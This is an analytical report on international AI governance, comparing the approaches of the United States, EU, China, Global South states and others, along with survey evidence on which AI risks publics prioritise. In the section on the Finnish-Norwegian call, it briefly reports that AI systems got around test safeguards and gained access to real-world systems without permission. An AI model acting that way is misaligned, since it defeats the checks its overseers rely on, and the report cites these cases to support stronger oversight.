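- Sovereignty-shaping countries have the highest capability in the Global South and want to write their own rules. India and Brazil try to shape the international agenda, while the UAE and Saudi Arabia build computing hubs. Türkiye, Egypt, Mexico and South Africa are also in this group.
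- External-embedding countries have weak capability and take most of their rules from the EU, UNESCO or regional organisations. They include most Caribbean and Pacific island states.

China appears in none of the four.

Nigeria fits the development-first type well. It ranks 70th for readiness, about 41% of its people use the internet, and it has roughly 28 data centres. Cai and Guan wrote in July that development-first countries accept that AI has risks but resist a debate confined to frontier safety. Nigeria's speech two months later matches that description.

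Vietnam fits the rule-balancing type poorly. A rule-balancing country should prefer voluntary guidance, and the Fudan report says Vietnam has no dedicated AI regulatory framework, but Vietnam's legislature had passed its AI law seven months before the report came out. Cai and Guan allow countries to move between types or mix them, which could accommodate Vietnam, but the typology becomes less predictive as it permits more exceptions.

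Under the typology, Barbados, as a Caribbean state, should mostly adopt rules made elsewhere. It may well do so at home, but it also brought the UN Secretary-General, ministers and AI companies together to discuss keeping frontier models under human control. Prime Minister Mia Mottley had already built a reputation with her campaign to reform climate finance. The typology was likely to miss Barbados's role abroad because none of its five capability measures covers diplomatic skill.

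The data also fit the types less closely than Cai and Guan suggest. They say that capability mainly explains what governments choose, and that there is a pronounced gap between the two stronger types and the two weaker ones. Yet Uruguay, which they place among the weakest, ranks 55th for readiness, ahead of South Africa (65th) and Mexico (77th), which they place among the strongest. Egypt, also in the strongest group, has 13 data centres, while Costa Rica has 12. Cai and Guan seem to have sorted some countries more by ambition than by capability. They acknowledge that Uruguay and Costa Rica are borderline cases.

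Their broader conclusion is more convincing. They expect countries in the Global South to cooperate loosely on particular problems, such as affordable compute, open models and data in local languages. They do not expect these countries to become a third pole beside the United States and China, because the countries want different things. The September speeches support this conclusion, and the Bridgetown participants proposed one cooperative project, shared regional pools of AI chips.

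### What leverage these states have

Congo's cobalt is the most obvious source of leverage, because the country mines about three quarters of the world's supply and can move the world price. When it suspended exports in February 2025 and replaced the ban with quotas that October, the price more than doubled within the year.

Congo's cobalt may not give it influence over AI. Most cobalt goes into batteries for cars and electronics, so carmakers would feel a shortage long before AI developers did. Chinese companies own many of the Congolese mines and refine most of the world's cobalt. Indonesia, the second-largest producer, gains customers whenever Congo cuts supply, and battery makers can switch to designs that need no cobalt. Congo can probably use its position to win investment in local processing plants, but it would find it harder to trade cobalt for a say in how companies test frontier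 models.

Governments outside the main AI powers have had more success using access to their customers as leverage, which has let them change what American companies do without a treaty. In July 2024 Brazil's data protection authority ordered Meta to stop training AI on Brazilians' posts. Meta complied, and the authority let it resume the next month after it agreed to inform users and make it easier to opt out. In January 2026 Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Elon Musk's chatbot Grok after people used it to make sexualised images of real women and children. Both countries restored access after receiving assurances about safeguards.

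Brazil and Indonesia each have more than 200 million people, but a company could leave Barbados, which has fewer than 300,000, and lose little. Blocking works only on services that a company runs itself, not on open-weight models that people have already downloaded.

Workers in poorer countries label much of the data that AI companies use for training. Kenyans earning less than $2 an hour read violent and sexual text so that OpenAI could make ChatGPT safer. These workers could in principle strike, and their governments could set minimum standards, but companies can easily move the work elsewhere. Remotasks, a platform owned by the American company Scale AI, left Kenya abruptly in March 2024. People who label data in Swahili or Yoruba are harder to replace than people who draw boxes around cars, so their leverage may grow if companies invest more in African languages.

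These regions hold 104 of the 193 votes in the UN General Assembly: 54 in Africa, 33 in Latin America and the Caribbean, 11 in ASEAN and 6 in the Gulf monarchies. If they voted together, they could pass an ordinary resolution, such as one extending the Global Dialogue or widening its mandate, but they would fall short of the two thirds needed on the most important questions. They may not vote together, however. Argentina and Nigeria, for example, might vote against a resolution that Barbados wanted. The Assembly's resolutions on AI are also not binding, so a majority could not make a company in California delay a model.

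Data centres give a host country something it can inspect, tax or, in an extreme case, shut down. Before construction, companies can play one country off against another. Once a company has spent billions on a site, the host's position improves. Malaysia has about 115 data centres and Indonesia 198, by Cai and Guan's count, against some 260 in the whole of Africa and more than 4,400 in the United States. (The count gives a small server building the same weight as a vast campus, so it is a poor guide to computing power.)

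Like India, these hosts still depend on the United States for the best chips. In November 2025 the American government allowed HUMAIN and G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 advanced Nvidia chips each, on condition that they met security and reporting requirements. The chips go out of date within a few years, so the Gulf states will have to keep asking for more. Their money and cheap energy get them a better deal than almost any other country in these regions could expect, but the American government can change the terms.

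## The United States, Europe, Japan and South Korea

The American government controls who can buy the best chips and objects most strongly to a global authority over AI. It prefers to work with chosen partners in groups that leave out China. The European Union, Japan and South Korea support talks at the UN, but they have written their own laws and do much of their detailed work on frontier AI in small groups.

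### Washington's objection to global governance

Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, set out the American position at a UN Security Council debate on 24 September 2025, but reports of his main sentence differ. The United Nations' summary, *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General*, reports that the United States rejects attempts by international bodies to assert "centralized control in global governance of AI". *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* (Klare, 2025) gives the phrase as "centralized control and global governance of AI". The first wording allows looser cooperation, while the second seems to reject global governance altogether. The UN labels its summary unofficial, which is some reason to prefer Klare's version.

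Kratsios argued that broad overregulation encourages centralisation, stifles innovation and makes it more likely that someone will use AI "for tyranny and conquest". He also called concern about "so-called 'existential risks'" an ideological fixation. The worry about concentrated power is reasonable, because a government that captured an agency with authority over every frontier model would gain a great deal of power. But neither of the two bodies the General Assembly had set up a month earlier can regulate anyone, so his objection applies much more to a possible future regulator than to the UN's present work.

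Tanner and colleagues report that the United States took part in the first Global Dialogue at working level, sending a senior adviser who spoke about AI adoption and economic growth.

### The June 2026 order on frontier models

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that gives the federal government early access to new frontier models. Agencies had until 1 August to design a voluntary framework for this access, according to Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026). Participating developers give the government up to 30 days with a model before releasing it to other trusted partners, who use it to find and fix weaknesses in critical infrastructure. A May draft allowed 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive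 Order* (2026).

The order creates no licence or permit for AI models. It leaves the purpose of the 30 days vague, so its supporters and critics can read it quite differently. Ropes & Gray's *Trump’s AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) points to classified benchmarks run by the National Security Agency and calls the order the administration's first direct involvement in evaluating frontier models before release. Tanner and colleagues, however, note that the order never directly mentions testing. They add that it gives the main roles to the Treasury and the security agencies, and only a consultative one to the standards agency whose AI centre already has evaluation agreements with five leading developers.

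Other governments have no part in this. If the benchmarks stay classified, a regulator in Jakarta or Berlin will see neither the tests nor the results for a model that people in its country will use. Some secrecy is justified because a list of the attacks a model can carry out would help attackers. But the secrecy means foreign officials may learn more from California, which since January 2026 has required the largest developers to publish their safety plans.

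### Pax Silica

Pax Silica is the closest thing the United States has to its own forum. It aims to secure the supply chains behind AI, from minerals and chips to energy and data centres. The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed* describes it as a coalition of trusted partners formed to compete with China.

According to the Hudson Institute, the United States founded it in December 2025 with Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia, Israel and the United Kingdom, and Qatar and the United Arab Emirates joined next. India followed in February 2026. Ten more partners signed at a summit in Washington in June, bringing the total to 24:

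- **Latin America:** Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador and Panama
- **Europe:** Germany, Greece, the Netherlands and the EU itself
- **Central Asia:** Kazakhstan

This is a wider group than the G7, and half of the June entrants are Latin American. The declaration they signed is not binding. Thirty-five countries, including the United States, signed a statement from the same summit in favour of "pro-growth" AI policy. Jacob Helberg, the State Department official in charge, said governments should approach AI through "the lens of opportunity" and not mainly through restriction, according to Prokerala's *US launches Pax Silica AI partnership* (2026). He called Pax Silica "an action platform, not another international bureaucracy".

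In Prokerala's *AI security* (2026), Helberg also described it as a "two-way street" whose members can shape its priorities. But the Carnegie Endowment reports that some commentators in India called it a "club" whose insiders could enforce chokepoints in the chip supply chain. Chinese officials make much the same complaint about "small clubs", although the Indian commentators are from a member country.

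Pax Silica now has a smaller group within it. On 15 November 2026 its first nine members and India signed the San Francisco Declaration, which proposes five working groups on subjects such as AI adoption, secure industrial hubs and technology security. Deccan Chronicle's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) says the partners agreed to treat the protection of AI supply chains as a shared task. The EU and the Latin American members did not sign. India therefore belongs to this inner group, although it has never been a member of the G7.

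The State Department said in March that it intended to allocate $250 million in foreign assistance to the Pax Silica Fund. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not establish how much of this Congress had approved or the department had spent. The best-defined project is a cargo-checking system worth up to $50 million, which would start in Panama's ports. Even the full $250 million would be a small fraction of the cost of one advanced chip factory, so most members probably join for access to American technology and investors.

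None of these projects concerns the safety of frontier models, and Pax Silica gives governments no forum to discuss loss of control over AI with the United States.

### Who may use American models and chips

In June 2026 the American government used national security powers to make Anthropic suspend access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals. According to the European AI Forum, an industry association, the suspension covered even foreigners living in the United States. It was brief, but GMF's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* concludes that it confirmed Europe's fears about depending on American models.

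The two models can find weaknesses in software and help to fix them. The United States has a reason to keep them from hostile states, but its blanket ban treated allies and adversaries alike. Such a ban keeps the models from a hospital in Lyon or a bank in Nairobi that wants to repair its systems before someone attacks them. The ban is also somewhat inconsistent with Helberg's advice later that month that governments should not approach AI mainly through restriction.

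At the G7 summit in Évian, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen argued that Europeans and Americans both gain if Europeans can safely use the best models, because they use each other's technology and their financial systems are connected (The National's *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* (2026)). The European AI Forum instead demanded investment in European AI, which would also benefit its members. The EU has pursued both approaches. It signed the Pax Silica declaration on 25 June, and the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) presents this as cooperation among trusted allies.

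The main change since the summer concerns chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the American export-control agency, announced a rule in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) to stop companies from getting around chip restrictions by renting computing power in another country. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), advanced chips now need a licence if they go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China or in other countries under an American arms embargo. They also need one to go to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, because the United States fears that buyers there will pass them on.

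The rule is probably not a punishment for joining WAICO. Indonesia, Malaysia and Brazil are founding members, but the rule also covers Singapore and Thailand, which have not joined. Membership of an American partnership does not protect a country from American export controls. Singapore is a founder of Pax Silica, and it signed the San Francisco Declaration on the same day that the agency announced the rule.

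The rule makes an exception for buyers with headquarters in the United States. An American cloud company can bring chips into Malaysia without the new licence, subject to reporting, while a Malaysian company has to apply for one. This makes it harder for governments that want AI sovereignty to own the machines they host.

### The EU's AI Act

The EU has taken almost the opposite approach from the United States. Its AI Act binds any company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU, wherever the company is based. A provider outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it. The Act can also apply to other AI systems when only their output is used in the EU, for example when a firm abroad screens job applicants for a European employer.

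Since August 2025 every provider of a new general-purpose model has had to:

- keep technical documentation on the model
- give companies that build on the model the information they need
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law
- publish a summary of the training data

Most free, open-source models are exempt from the first two duties. The exemption ends if a model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes once training has used more than 10²⁵ calculations. Providers of systemic-risk models must also test them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and must reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. A voluntary code of practice explains how to do this and includes loss of control and help with biological weapons in its list of risks, so European law addresses catastrophic risk more directly than most of the laws described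 so far.

The Commission could not enforce these duties for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, carry out its own evaluation of a model and order the provider to restrict or withdraw it. It can also fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Models that were already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

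Like China's interim measures, the Act has a gap before release, because it exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market.

The EU has also postponed part of the law. Tanner and colleagues report that the rules on high-risk systems, such as those companies use to choose employees or decide who gets a loan, have been delayed by 16 months. Most of these rules will now apply from December 2027 instead of August 2026. Transparency rules, which among other things require chatbots to tell people they are talking to a machine, took effect on schedule. Vietnam's similar rules on high-risk systems came into force before the EU's.

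The EU's record on inclusion is mixed. It supports a UN role, and at the Global Dialogue its representative called for a credible, independent scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom. But the EU wrote the AI Act alone, and governments such as Kenya's and Brazil's had no vote on duties that their companies must meet to sell in Europe. People in those countries may still benefit from the Brussels Effect if developers sell the same, safer models everywhere. However, the Commission can withdraw a dangerous model only from the EU market.

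### Japan, South Korea and the Hiroshima process

Japan's parliament passed an AI law in May 2025, mainly to promote the technology. The law asks companies to cooperate with government policy but sets no fines for those that refuse. The government can investigate harmful uses, give guidance and publicise what it finds. This approach relies on companies caring about their reputation with officials, so it may work better for a large Japanese firm than for a small developer abroad.

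South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, is stricter. Companies must label AI-generated content and manage the risks of "high-impact" systems in areas such as health care and hiring. Developers of models trained with at least 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the EU's threshold, have extra safety duties. Large foreign providers must appoint a representative in the country. But the maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), a negligible sum for a leading American developer, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

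Internationally, Japan still supports the G7's Hiroshima AI Process, which asks developers of advanced AI to test their models before and after release, report on their limits and invest in security. Since 2025, companies have been able to publish answers through the OECD to a common set of questions about how they do this. G7 officials updated the questions in May 2026, but Tanner and colleagues found no reference to the process in the leaders' texts from the Évian summit a month later.

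Other countries have a limited role in the process because the Friends Group's members joined after seven governments and the EU had written the principles. Japan may soon have another chance to include more countries, since Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi told the UN in September that Japan wants to host an AI summit. South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, told the same session that no country should miss out on AI's basic benefits, and proposed a Global AI Hub to prevent this (Jahangir and Hendrix). His concern is closer to India's or Bangladesh's than to that of the United States.

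### The dispute over inviting China to Bletchley

In 2023, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak invited China to Britain's summit on catastrophic AI risk. He acknowledged that some people wanted to exclude China but argued that a serious AI strategy had to at least try to engage all the leading AI powers. James Cleverly, then foreign secretary, thought that Britain could not manage the risks of AI while ignoring one of the main countries developing it.

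Liz Truss, Sunak's predecessor, wrote to him shortly before the summit and asked him to withdraw the invitation. She argued that Beijing saw AI as a means of state control and a tool of national security, and that Britain should work with its allies instead. Other Conservative members of parliament shared her distrust. British newspapers had recently reported that police had arrested a parliamentary researcher on suspicion of spying for China, which he denied. (Prosecutors dropped the case in 2025.)

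Sunak stood by the invitation, and China's vice-minister of science and technology attended and backed the Bletchley Declaration. But on the second day Britain left China out of a smaller group of governments and companies that agreed to work together on testing frontier models before and after release. This was a sensible compromise if the aim was to protect sensitive information, but it excluded China from the most practical response to the dangers it had helped identify.

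The summit did not settle whether Truss was right to doubt that Beijing would cooperate in good faith, because the declaration contained no obligations that China could have broken. Sunak's argument is stronger for accidents and misuse that could harm both countries than for surveillance, where Truss's concern carries more weight.

Prime Minister Andy Burnham said in September 2026 that he would use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a single set of global principles and standards for AI. China, India, Brazil and South Africa are all G20 members, so there can be no dispute over whether to invite them.

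### The Finnish-Norwegian call

On 21 September 2026 Finland and Norway launched an appeal to keep frontier AI under human control. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) refers to recent cases in which AI systems got around test safeguards and gained access to real-world systems without permission. It makes three demands:

1. Companies should develop transparent safety procedures, including mandatory testing before release, and give qualified independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks.
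2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and ensure that countries in all regions have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
3. UN members should build on existing bodies and explore a new international institution. It could set standards, help verify compliance and call states together when models cross certain capability thresholds.

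The demand for mandatory testing is oddly placed, because only a government can make a test mandatory for a company. The proposal for an institution is bolder, though the signatories promise only to "explore" it. They also ask for stronger oversight "without widening the gap" in access to AI's benefits, in response to the fear that safety rules will exclude poorer countries.

Twenty-two leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission supported the call at its launch, including both Finland's president and its prime minister. Two of the 22, the presidents of Kenya and South Africa, clearly came from the Global South. Wider definitions would bring the total to seven by adding the signatories from Kazakhstan, Türkiye, Bahrain, the United Arab Emirates and Singapore. The other fifteen represented European countries, the Commission, Canada and Australia. None of the 22 came from Latin America.

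Seven out of 22 is a reasonable start for a text that two Nordic governments organised. Kenya, South Africa and Kazakhstan had joined WAICO two months earlier, and evidently did not think that supporting China's organisation prevented them from asking for stricter control of frontier models. President Alexander Stubb said that countries could compete, cooperate or withdraw, and that cooperation was the right choice (President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026)).

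The United States and China were the most important countries that did not sign. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, also noted that Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed by the next day. The signatories could require tests before companies sell models to their citizens, but they could not inspect the laboratories that make most frontier models.

In November, Britain, France and Japan signed a declaration with six other governments, including Sierra Leone and Bahrain, at a meeting hosted by President Emmanuel Macron. According to Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories will develop a common framework for evaluating frontier models and publish their non-sensitive findings in a shared repository. Companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft also signed, and promised to have ways to shut down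 models under their control, even during training.

*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Paris Call sets no shared limits on risk and that the French safety group CeSIA thought it was too weak. Google, Meta, China and the United States did not sign, although US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent joined the talks. His presence suggests that the United States will discuss the risks of frontier AI in a small meeting, even if it will not accept a global authority.

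### Seven approaches compared

Kenya represents Africa in the table below, although its rules are not typical of the whole continent. The last column lists the forums where each government has made the most effort, which is a better guide to its preferences than its general statements about cooperation.

| Government | Binding or voluntary | Main risks targeted | Enforcer | Preferred forum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
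| United States | Voluntary federal framework for models, but binding export controls and some binding state laws | Cyberattacks, theft of technology and use by adversaries | Commerce Department for export controls, and state authorities for state laws | Pax Silica and deals with individual countries |
| European Union | Binding, with most high-risk rules delayed until December 2027 | Systemic risk from the largest models, and harm to safety and rights | European Commission for general-purpose models, and mostly national authorities for other systems | G7 and UN |
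| China | Binding for public services, voluntary on loss of control | Political and other illegal content, and unlabelled AI content | Cyberspace Administration of China | UN and WAICO |
| India | Voluntary guidelines, with binding rules on labels and removal | Deepfakes and unlawful content | Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology | UN for rules, Pax Silica for technology |
| Brazil | AI bill not yet law as of July 2026, but binding data protection law | Discrimination, unfair automated decisions and misuse of personal data | Data protection authority | Several, including BRICS, GPAI and WAICO |
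| South Korea | Binding, with no fines in at least the first year | Unlabelled content, high-impact uses and the largest models | Ministry of Science and ICT | AI summits, Pax Silica and the network of safety institutes |
| Kenya | Voluntary AI strategy, but binding data protection law | Misuse of personal data | Data protection commissioner | Several, including the network of safety institutes and WAICO |

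## Do countries disagree about which AI risks matter most?

Countries' official positions on AI risk fit badly with the split that people who follow AI diplomacy often describe, between rich countries that fear catastrophe and poorer ones that want development. The United States opposes global safety rules, while Barbados, Kenya and South Africa have called for tighter control of frontier AI. There were also exceptions at the New Delhi summit in February 2026. In *The global south demands a voice on AI at India summit* (Davison, 2026), Michael Kratsios of the White House argues that a focus on safety "inhibits a competitive ecosystem". Rachel Adams, who runs the Global Centre on AI Governance, a research organisation in South Africa, says she does not see why the technology can't slow down.

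The UN's consultation before the Global Dialogue and several large opinion surveys give a better idea of how many people hold each view than a few quotations can, though both sources have serious gaps.

### The consultation before the Global Dialogue

Only governments ranked capacity-building first in the consultation, while most other groups ranked safety first. The consultation drew more than 1,500 written submissions from organisations and individuals, according to IT-Online. Transparency, accountability and human oversight also ranked high. More than 500 submissions asked for the process to continue after July.

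More than half of the submissions came from Asia and Africa, and civil society groups sent the largest share, according to Global Network Initiative's *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. That makes it harder to dismiss the preference for safety as a Western one. But the regional figure covers all submitters, so it does not show what African or Asian civil society groups chose.

The wording of the question matters a good deal here. The form listed seven themes from the General Assembly's resolution:

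- safe, secure and trustworthy AI
- AI capacity-building
- social, economic, ethical, cultural, linguistic and technical implications
- interoperability of governance approaches
- human rights
- transparency, accountability and human oversight
- open-source software, open data and open models

Each organisation could pick up to four of the seven options as its priorities "for urgent action and active engagement by your entity". Only some of the options describe a danger. Capacity-building, for example, is a remedy, and a ministry might pick it because the UN can plausibly supply training, even if the ministry fears loss of control as much as any campaign group does. The ranking therefore shows what governments want to work on at the UN, which may differ from what they fear most.

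Allowing four choices also makes it harder to tell the groups' priorities apart. Someone who picked four of the seven themes at random would include any given theme 57% of the time (4/7) and both safety and capacity-building 29% of the time (4/7 × 3/6). A group could rank safety first by a few votes even if nearly all its members also picked capacity-building.

Some organisations raised both safety and fairness between countries. The Global South Alliance (GSA, 2026) asked for agreed "AI red lines", as well as financing and a roadmap for national capacity-building. Global Digital Justice Forum's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) justifies its concern for safety by citing the International AI Safety Report, an expert review of the evidence on advanced AI. It also calls for the Dialogue to adopt "common but differentiated responsibilities", a principle from climate talks under which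 the countries that contributed most to a problem take more responsibility for fixing it.

Other civil society groups sided with the governments. Davies's *Consultation Response on UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* picked capacity-building and three other themes, but not safety. Davies wanted capacity-building to include people's ability to decide whether to use AI at all, which most ministries probably didn't mean by the term.

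"Safety" can also mean different things. *Submission to the United Nations Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), from the business and human rights group IHRB, uses the word to cover large-scale harms, cybersecurity and reliability. Someone who voted for safety could thus be worried about a chatbot that gives bad medical advice or about a model that helps someone build a pathogen. The European think tank CFG complained that all seven themes concern what AI does to people now and leave out irreversible choices. Respondents who feared human extinction most had no theme that clearly matched their concern.

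The consultation can show which arguments organised groups will put in writing, and that demand for safety rules extends well beyond the countries that build frontier AI. Because respondents volunteered, it does not measure what share of Kenyans or Brazilians agree with the submissions. A group that campaigns on AI safety had an obvious reason to respond, while a farmers' association may never have heard of it. Some submitters also argued about their own place in the talks, including CCIA (2026), a trade association for technology companies, which asked for industry to take part "on equal footing with governments".

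The result could also reflect a split between countries rather than between governments and everybody else. Most UN members are developing countries. If every government had replied, and all the developing ones had put capacity-building first while all the rich ones had put safety first, governments as a group would still have put capacity-building first. Ruling this out would require comparing governments with civil society groups from the same countries.

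### What opinion surveys show

Pollsters choose whom to ask, which removes some of the self-selection. Four large surveys allow a rough comparison between countries: the World Risk Poll, which Gallup ran for the Lloyd's Register Foundation, a British charity; the *AI Monitor*, from the polling company Ipsos; *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), from the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG; and *How People Around the World View AI* (2025), from the Pew Research Center in Washington.

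| Survey | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Risk Poll, 2019 | About 150,000 people in 142 countries, by phone or in person | Will AI mostly help or mostly harm people in your country over the next 20 years? | Mostly harm: just under half in both Latin America and North America, 11% in East Asia |
| Ipsos, 2024 | About 23,700 people in 32 countries, mostly online | Do AI products and services have more benefits than drawbacks? | Yes: 83% in China, 80% in Indonesia, 39% in the United States, 36% in the Netherlands |
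| KPMG and Melbourne, 2024–25 | More than 48,000 people in 47 countries, online | Are you willing to trust AI systems? | Yes: 57% in emerging economies, 39% in advanced ones |
| Pew, 2025 | More than 30,000 people in 25 countries, by phone, online or in person | Does the growing use of AI in daily life make you more concerned or more excited? | More concerned: 50% in the United States, 48% in Brazil, about a fifth in India, 16% in South Korea |

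(The questions are paraphrases.)

Wealth explains at most part of the pattern in these results. Some of them fit the common claim. In the KPMG survey, roughly three quarters or more of respondents in Nigeria and India were willing to trust AI, along with about two thirds in China, compared with about four in ten in the United States. But Brazilians are almost as worried as Americans, and South Koreans, who are much richer than Brazilians, worry least of all. In the 2019 poll, too, Latin America was close to North America and far from East Asia.

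People who like AI may also want strict rules for it. In the KPMG survey, 70% of all respondents said AI needed regulation, and Davies used this result to argue that the public wants action. A Nigerian can consistently trust an AI tutor and want the government to regulate it, just as someone who flies often can support aviation safety rules.

Pew also asked whom people trusted to regulate AI well. In the median country, 53% trusted the EU, 37% the United States and 27% China. In India, 89% trusted their own government. So there is little public demand for either of the two leading AI powers to write the rules.

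The surveys rely on online panels, which makes comparisons between countries less reliable. These panels consist of people with internet access who have signed up to answer questions, usually for a small reward. Requiring internet access excludes few adults in the United States, but only about 41% of people in Nigeria use the internet, and panel members are likely to be more urban and better educated than even that group. Pollsters can give extra weight to the few older or rural people on a panel, but not to people outside it.

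Surveying only people with internet access can produce a large error. If 80% of Nigerians with access trusted AI, and nobody knew what the 59% without access thought, trust in the whole population could be anywhere from 33% (if nobody offline trusts AI) to 92% (if everybody offline does). Both extremes are unrealistic, but a headline figure for "Nigerians" doesn't show that range. Ipsos warns that its samples in countries such as Brazil, India and Indonesia represent the more connected part of the population.

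Pew interviewed people face to face in India, Nigeria and Brazil, which avoids most of this bias. It found that few Indians are mainly concerned about AI, which suggests that the optimism is not just a product of online panels. However, only 14% of Indians in the survey had heard or read a lot about AI, compared with about half of Americans. Low concern among people who have barely heard of a technology is weak evidence of how they would weigh its dangers.

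An even bigger limitation is that none of these four headline questions separates one AI risk from another. Someone who is "more concerned than excited" might be thinking of layoffs, fake videos or human extinction. The questions also don't cover whether companies should slow down. In a 2025 Future of Life Institute poll of 2,000 American adults, 64% said nobody should build superhuman AI until it is proven safe, or ever. But the institute campaigns for that position, and a poll of one rich country cannot show whether Indians or Nigerians disagree. All of this polling predates the frontier models and safety incidents of 2026, so opinion may have changed since.

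### The same words in different guidelines

Researchers have also looked for common ground by comparing the ethical guidelines for AI that governments, companies and other organisations publish. *The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines* (Jobin, Ienca and Vayena, 2019) collected 84 of them and counted how many mentioned each principle. No principle appeared in all 84, but transparency appeared in 73, justice and fairness in 68, and non-maleficence (avoiding harm) in 60.

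The counts make agreement look broader than it is, because the documents use the same words to mean different things. Jobin and colleagues found that non-maleficence covered everything from discrimination and invasion of privacy to cyberwarfare. The guidelines also differed on why a principle mattered, whom it applied to and how to carry it out. Two governments could therefore sign a text promising to avoid harm, one thinking of biased loan decisions and the other of runaway AI, without noticing the difference. The word *ānquán* causes a similar problem in translations of Chinese documents.

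Some principles were rare, perhaps partly because of who wrote the guidelines. Only 6 of the 84 documents mentioned solidarity, on which the Global Digital Justice Forum bases its whole approach to AI governance. The United States and the United Kingdom together produced more than a third of the documents, while Africa and South America were represented only through international organisations.

A larger review, *Worldwide AI ethics* (Corrêa et al., 2023), examined 200 documents from 37 countries and again found transparency, safety and fairness among the most common principles. About two thirds of the documents came from North America and Western Europe, and less than 5% came from South America, Africa and Oceania combined. The claim that the world agrees on AI ethics therefore rests largely on documents from two regions. Countries missing from the sample might well agree, but the review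 did not measure their views.

Both reviews also depend on which documents the reviewers could find and read. A speech in Amharic or a court ruling on a digital identity system would not count as a guideline, even if it had more practical effect than a company's list of principles. Submissions to the UN consultation suggest that these omissions matter to the people concerned. The African Observatory on Responsible AI's *Submission to the UN call for written input for the Global Dialogue* argues that AI brings different opportunities and challenges to Africa than to other regions. CADE's *Civil society submission urges UN AI dialogue to prioritise Global Majority governance* summarises a submission from the Tech Global Institute, which objects to treating policies from Asia, Africa and Latin America as secondary adaptations of European or American ones.

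*AI Ethics in the Public, Private, and NGO Sectors* (Schiff, Borenstein and colleagues, 2021) instead compared guidelines by type of organisation, using 112 documents from 25 countries. Documents from governments and NGOs covered more ethical topics than companies' documents did, and engaged more with law. On this measure governments are closer to NGOs than to companies, which is some reason not to exaggerate the divide in the UN consultation.

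### Does talk of catastrophe crowd out present harms?

Many critics of the early AI summits thought that fear of a future catastrophe was drawing attention away from harms that people already suffered. An editorial in the journal *Nature* made this argument in June 2023, a few months before the Bletchley summit. Ministers have limited time and research funders have limited money, so work on a hypothetical superintelligence leaves less of both for existing problems, such as a welfare algorithm that has already cut off someone's benefits.

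The choice of which AI risks to prioritise matters to countries outside the AI powers partly because it determines who counts as an expert. The people who know most about frontier models escaping control work in a few laboratories in California, London and Beijing, while people in Nairobi or São Paulo may know more about the exploitation of data workers or biased welfare decisions. A forum that puts catastrophe first can therefore unintentionally exclude most of the world.

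Survey experiments can partly test whether warnings about AI catastrophe distract people from AI's present harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three such experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and the United Kingdom. Some participants read headlines about AI destroying humanity, while others read about its present harms or its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about bias, misinformation or lost jobs. Participants remained more concerned about present harms than about catastrophe.

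Hoes and Gilardi's study is decent evidence against crowding out among individual readers in two rich countries, but weaker evidence about institutions. A person can worry about two things at once more easily than a three-person delegation can attend two meetings, and the study did not cover budgets or agendas.

At the UN, other concerns seem, if anything, to be crowding out catastrophic risk. Bletchley concentrated on frontier AI, but the seven themes of the Global Dialogue barely touch on irreversible harm, as CFG complained. Tech Policy Press' *The World Doesn't Need Another UN AI Declaration. It Needs Architecture*, written from Asia and the Pacific, argues that AI is arriving there before the laws, technical skills and civic groups needed to question it. It adds that the region has "barely moved the needle" on discussing catastrophic and existential risk because policymakers are busy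 trying to keep up with foreign technology.

Their complaint points to the best reply to the critics, which is that poorer countries are badly protected against both kinds of harm. If someone used AI to start another pandemic, people in these countries would probably wait longest for a vaccine, as they did with Covid-19. At the end of 2021, roughly one African in ten was fully vaccinated, compared with about seven in ten people in high-income countries. A country with few computer security staff would struggle with both ordinary AI-assisted fraud and an attack on its power grid. Such a country may be able to do very little about catastrophic risk alone, so it should not necessarily spend its scarce money on it. But its people have as much reason as anyone to want the governments of countries where AI is developed to act.

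Some remedies help with both kinds of risk. The Tech Global Institute wants regional units that can audit AI systems, and evaluation benchmarks in more languages. An auditor who learns to check whether a hospital's chatbot gives dangerous advice in Bengali can use those skills to check whether a model refuses to help with a weapon in Bengali. Incident reporting and independent testing also help with both.

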